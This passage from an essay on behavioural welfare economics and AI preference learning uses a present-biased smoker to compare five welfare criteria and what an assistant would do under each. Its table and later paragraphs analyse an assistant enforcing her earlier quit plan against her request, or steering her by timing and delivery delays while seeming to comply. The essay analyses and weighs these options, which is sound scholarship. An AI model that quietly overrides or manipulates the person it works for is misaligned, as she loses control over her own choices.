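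### Whether a consistent person lies underneath

The long-run standard, endorsement on reflection, and the sharpened versions of Bernheim and Rangel's rule all give some of the smoker's preferences more authority than others. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this often imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

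They illustrate the point with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, judge choices by what people would decide with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. An imagined person called SuperReasoner has all of these but otherwise feels as Joe does. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing in those facts determines how to trade health against enjoyment, he can choose whichever he feels inclined towards because of the display without making an error. His choices then depend on the display, just as Joe's do, and there is no hidden preference to recover.

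This argument is strong for the choice between cake and fruit, but weaker for the smoker, who has a view about which of her choices is the lapse. Infante and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a person into two systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a reasoning process inside her. This avoids the psychological objection, but consistency alone doesn't show which attitude she should change. The smoker could become consistent either by quitting or by dropping her plans to quit.

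Infante and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to respect people's choices without looking for preferences behind them. They note that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want their representatives to respect those choices. On this view, the smoker's assistant works for her and should buy the cigarettes. She can still ask for help quitting, which weakens the usual objection that this view leaves her with a habit she is trying to escape. A harder problem is that she gives conflicting instructions. If she asks on Sunday for a lock on the cupboard and on Monday for the key, the assistant needs a rule about which request counts, and this view doesn't include one.

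Their other suggestion is "regularisation". A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on. She has to decide something, so she can fit a consistent model to those answers without claiming that the patient held the resulting preferences all along. A learner could likewise set β to 1, but its designer would then have to defend that as a choice rather than as a discovery about the smoker.

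### Why "bias" is a value judgement

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and a bias is any way the planner differs from a perfectly rational one. But people use "bias" for very different things. A short planning horizon changes how someone calculates consequences. Weakness of will changes how much weight she gives to preferences she already has. A prejudice works just like a preference, except that she would rather not have it. A recommender that keeps showing people what they agree with can make their views more extreme and so change their preferences.

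It is fairly safe to call a short planning horizon a bias, because a chess novice who overlooks a trap will herself change her move once she sees it. Present bias affects how much weight a person gives to immediate rewards relative to later ones, so a modeller who calls it a bias has already decided what the right weights are.

Two models fit the same smoker equally well, predicting the same resolutions and lapses. In one, she values a cigarette at −2 and has a bias that makes her smoke. In the other, she cares twice as much about the present, and a cigarette is worth 3 to her each time she lights one. The welfare criteria differ on whether the ½ belongs to the planner or to her values.

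Economists who use the long-run standard also correct the inconsistency caused by β but usually keep the impatience in δ. Suppose another smoker has no present bias but a daily δ of 0.7. A cigarette today is worth 8 − 7 = 1 to her, and she would choose now to smoke one next week as well. These economists would usually let her smoke, even though she ignores 30% of the next day's harm.

Defining true preferences can also be circular. If a person's true preferences are what remains after a modeller removes the person's biases, the modeller can't also define a bias as a departure from true preferences. Thaler and Sunstein's "complete self-control" has this problem, because the modeller has to know which desire should be in control. If a learner drops conflicting preferences to get a single reward function, it can end up treating even a preference the person endorses as a bias.

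### What a system acting for her should do

According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the main difference between approaches is whether they infer a person's values by requiring independence from context or by treating her as sovereign over her choices. For an assistant that can order the smoker's cigarettes, this affects what it does when she asks for a packet on Monday:

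| Criterion | Conclusion about the smoker | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run preferences | She should quit today | Enforces her plan, if that costs her less than smoking would |
| Improvement for every self | Never smoking beats smoking every day, but one last cigarette is unranked | Offers a commitment that starts tomorrow |
| Choices that don't conflict | Unranked, unless evidence discredits her choices near cues | Complies, or follows commitments she made away from cues |
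| Endorsement on reflection | She should quit if that is the desire she identifies with | Asks again when she is calm |
| Respect for the choice as made | Whatever she chooses | Complies, and sets up a commitment if she wants one |

Enforcing the plan is risky if the learner has misread her. A consistent smoker who gets a pleasure of 3 and suffers no harm would smoke just as often as one who wants to quit. Stopping a cigarette gains 2 for the smoker who wants to quit and loses 3 for the consistent one. Even by the long-run standard, enforcement is worthwhile only if the learner is more than 60% sure that she wants to quit, and any resentment at being overruled would raise that threshold. An optional commitment is safer because the consistent smoker can decline it. A naive smoker who needs the commitment can also decline it, which is a reason to show her how her earlier plans turned out.

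When an assistant asks a person again what she wants, the timing can determine her answer. A smoker who says on Sunday, while planning her week, that she wants to quit may say otherwise if asked as she reaches for a cigarette. An assistant that always asks at one of these times therefore favours the preference she has then. A delay between ordering cigarettes and receiving them also favours her plan to quit, even though the assistant appears to do as she asked.

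All five criteria allow the assistant to correct mistakes of fact. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Warning these visitors doesn't require a theory of the self. The criteria also allow the assistant to offer a commitment, as long as the person understands it and can refuse.

For this smoker, the dispute is about cigarettes with a pleasure between 5 and 10. She would refuse anything below 5 both in advance and on the day, so the assistant can safely cancel a forgotten subscription to cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Above 10, she would choose to smoke at both times, and under most of the criteria the assistant would let her. Under Frankfurt's it might not, if she wished she were a different kind of person. Her selves would also not all agree if tomorrow's self cared nothing for yesterday's pleasure,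 but that would be true even of someone with no present bias. The disputed range shrinks as β approaches 1, and at β = 0.9 it covers only pleasures between 9 and 10.
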